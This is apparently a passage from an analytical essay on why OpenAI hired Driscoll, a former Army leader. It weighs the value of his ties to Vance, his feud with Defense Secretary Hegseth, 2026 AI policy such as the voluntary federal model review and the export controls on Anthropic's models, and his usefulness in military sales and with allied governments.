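On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). National security agencies could get early access to the models most capable of hacking. But the review is voluntary, and the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). OpenAI could legally decline the review and release its model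 anyway.

The administration settled the details of its framework for testing AI models in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It had still not published them by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check which models the framework covered or what would happen if testers found a problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued in October for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith". Companies that take part presumably know the terms, but much may depend on how officials apply them, and a well-connected adviser could help with that.

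Export controls are compulsory. In June the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on June 30, and access began returning the next day, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic had launched the models on June 9, so the restrictions lasted three weeks at most. That is still a lot of time to lose for a company whose newest model may lead the market for only a few months.

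The government's reasons are unclear. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that Commerce acted after reviewing national security concerns and that Anthropic had worked with the government. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported that nobody had told the company why it faced the controls. Both accounts can be true, since "national security" could cover a reason that officials prefer not to give. The controls came after Hegseth called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but the timing does not prove that Commerce was punishing the company.

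Hegseth's designation was a third kind of pressure, because it threatened Anthropic's sales to military contractors. Gold was therefore right about the administration's influence but used the wrong word for it. Under the June order, officials cannot formally forbid OpenAI from releasing a model in the United States, but they can make the release much less profitable.

### Who decides

Several departments have authority over AI companies. Commerce controls exports, and Hegseth decides which suppliers the Pentagon will accept. On October 4 Trump added a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that its heads are Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump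 announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

Trump said the task force would consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of essential infrastructure, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force would probably need a new law before it could license models, but its members already have considerable powers. For example, Bessent's department leads reviews of foreign investment in American companies, which could matter to OpenAI if Gulf funds buy large stakes.

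### What the friendship with Vance is worth

Vance's seat on the task force is the best evidence that OpenAI wanted influence with the administration. If Commerce were considering export controls on OpenAI's next model, Driscoll could legally call Vance and explain why the company opposed them, provided he was not also helping a foreign government that wanted the model. With a share sale ahead, OpenAI has a strong reason to avoid Anthropic's experience, because investors would dislike a sudden government restriction on its main product.

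But this explanation relies on what Driscoll could do, since OpenAI's description of his job does not mention relations with the administration. Ball's unit has that task in writing. Ball has quarrelled in public with a senior Pentagon official, so the company might want someone else to deal with the administration. But it already has Altman, who has met key White House advisers, according to CBS News.

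Driscoll's standing in the White House may also have weakened since OpenAI hired him. He had reportedly taken his complaints about Hegseth to Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff. According to Gordon, Seligman and Wise (2026), in *Hegseth Mounts Aggressive Campaign to Fight Pending Impeachment*, Trump announced on November 6 that his next chief of staff would be Stephen Miller, with whom Hegseth has long aligned himself. Driscoll still has Vance as an ally, but Vance's influence depends on Trump.

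The friendship could be worth more after 2028. If Vance ran for president and won, OpenAI would have an adviser who had known the president since law school. That would be valuable even if Driscoll never mentioned the company to Vance, because other people would assume that he could. But this scenario is unlikely, and Driscoll might well leave OpenAI to join the campaign.

### Hegseth is still in charge

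For a few days in November, it looked as though Hegseth, Driscoll's main opponent, might go. After the election, Trump asked advisers whether Hegseth should stay, according to unnamed sources in CBS News' *Trump asking advisers if Hegseth should go, sources say*. In public, Trump said Hegseth was doing "a very good job", according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Hegseth doing ‘a very good job’ as questions swirl* (2026). Tim Parlatore, an adviser to Hegseth, told Gordon and colleagues that the secretary intended "to serve the full four years".

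On November 9 Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman, reintroduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth. The next day the House voted 211 to 204 to send them to a committee, which stopped the effort for the time being (Kime, 2026, *House Republicans sidestep effort to impeach Hegseth*). Hegseth was still in office on December 1, when *Is the Defense Department really cutting 20% of its generals?* (Myers, 2026) reported that his office would not discuss progress on his order to cut a fifth of generals and admirals.

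Hegseth could remain defence secretary for some time. Democrats will be able to impeach him once they control the House in January, but removing him would take two-thirds of the Senate. Croucher (2026) argued in *Why Pete Hegseth just became more valuable to Donald Trump* that losing Congress gave Trump more use for a defence secretary who reliably says yes. By contrast, President George W. Bush replaced Donald Rumsfeld the day after a similar defeat in 2006. Croucher's argument is only an interpretation of Trump's motives, but it is consistent with Hegseth keeping his job.

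If Trump changes his mind, Driscoll is one possible replacement. *Who could replace Pete Hegseth if he's impeached* (Cook, 2026) listed him first, ahead of Florida governor Ron DeSantis and Senator Joni Ernst. The order means little, because Cook cited old rumours about Driscoll but a CBS report that Trump officials were suggesting DeSantis. Trump would have good reason to act before January, while Republicans still control the Senate and can quickly confirm his choice.

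OpenAI would lose its new adviser if Driscoll returned to the Pentagon, and ethics rules would normally keep him out of specific matters involving the company for a year. Still, investors might welcome the news, judging by how share prices responded to earlier cabinet nominations.

### Does the feud make him a liability?

It probably does at the Pentagon, though there is no public sign that Hegseth has objected to the hire or treated OpenAI worse because of it. His dispute with Anthropic was over contract terms, not staff, and the Pentagon has accepted OpenAI's terms. Hegseth also needs suppliers for the classified networks, and punishing a second leading AI company would leave him with fewer.

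The greater risk is that officers will avoid Driscoll. Hegseth has already blocked dozens of promotions and wants to finish the cut in generals and admirals by the start of 2027. A one-star general hoping for a second star has little to gain from being seen with a man who reportedly complained to the White House about Hegseth.

For now this hurts OpenAI less than it might seem, because even if Driscoll and Hegseth were friends, ethics law would bar Driscoll from lobbying the Pentagon's generals and political appointees until September 2028. If Hegseth serves until January 2029, Driscoll will have less than five months to lobby them lawfully while Hegseth is in charge.

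The feud could help Driscoll elsewhere. Some Republicans in Congress have doubts about Hegseth too. Gordon and colleagues reported that James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, said there were "a lot of questions" about him. Driscoll can talk to such members as someone who worked with Hegseth and left, and Democrats may find him easier to deal with than a loyalist. The next administration, of either party, may also count the quarrel in his favour.

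### Military sales

Gwanhoo Lee of American University told Rogelberg that OpenAI was putting resources into defence because it saw high demand for AI there. The company's contracts and earlier hires support his explanation. Driscoll could help its sales teams without calling anyone at the Pentagon, by explaining how an Army office applies his directive on commercial software or why it might reject a proposal. The Army is also a natural target for growth, because it is large and has no publicly known contract of its own with OpenAI.

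But Pentagon sales are a weak explanation for why OpenAI chose Driscoll in particular. OpenAI won its most important military agreement eight months before it hired him, and it already employs people who know the department. If it mainly wanted more orders from Hegseth's Pentagon, it would have done better to hire someone Hegseth likes.

### Practical knowledge and allied governments

Driscoll's practical knowledge is a believable but limited reason for the hire. Katrina Mulligan and Joseph Larson could already tell OpenAI's engineers a good deal about the Pentagon, but Driscoll adds recent experience leading the Army. He knows which of the Army's newest rules officials take seriously and what went wrong when the Army tried to buy drones and software quickly in 2025 and 2026. That knowledge will lose much of its value within a few years, perhaps sooner if his successors undo his changes.

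Access to allied governments better explains why OpenAI hired him. OpenAI said the job would focus particularly on allies, and the law restricts him least in dealing with them. He also knows officials in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe from the peace talks.

The controls on Anthropic's models give allies a new reason to worry about losing access, and so to want an adviser like Driscoll. He can explain how the White House and the Pentagon are likely to view the issue, though he may not yet help a ministry argue its case to them.

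His quarrel with Hegseth could help or hurt OpenAI abroad. It might recommend him to a European defence minister who has found Hegseth difficult, but a minister who needs the Pentagon's help with an arms purchase might avoid being seen with Driscoll.

OpenAI's stated reason for the hire, helping allies, deserves some caution because the company would rather talk about that than about selling to them. If Driscoll persuades a ministry to adopt ChatGPT or Daybreak, OpenAI gains a customer as well as a partner. The analysts who see the hire as a way to sell more to governments may be right about the motive, even if the first new customers are in Europe or the Gulf.
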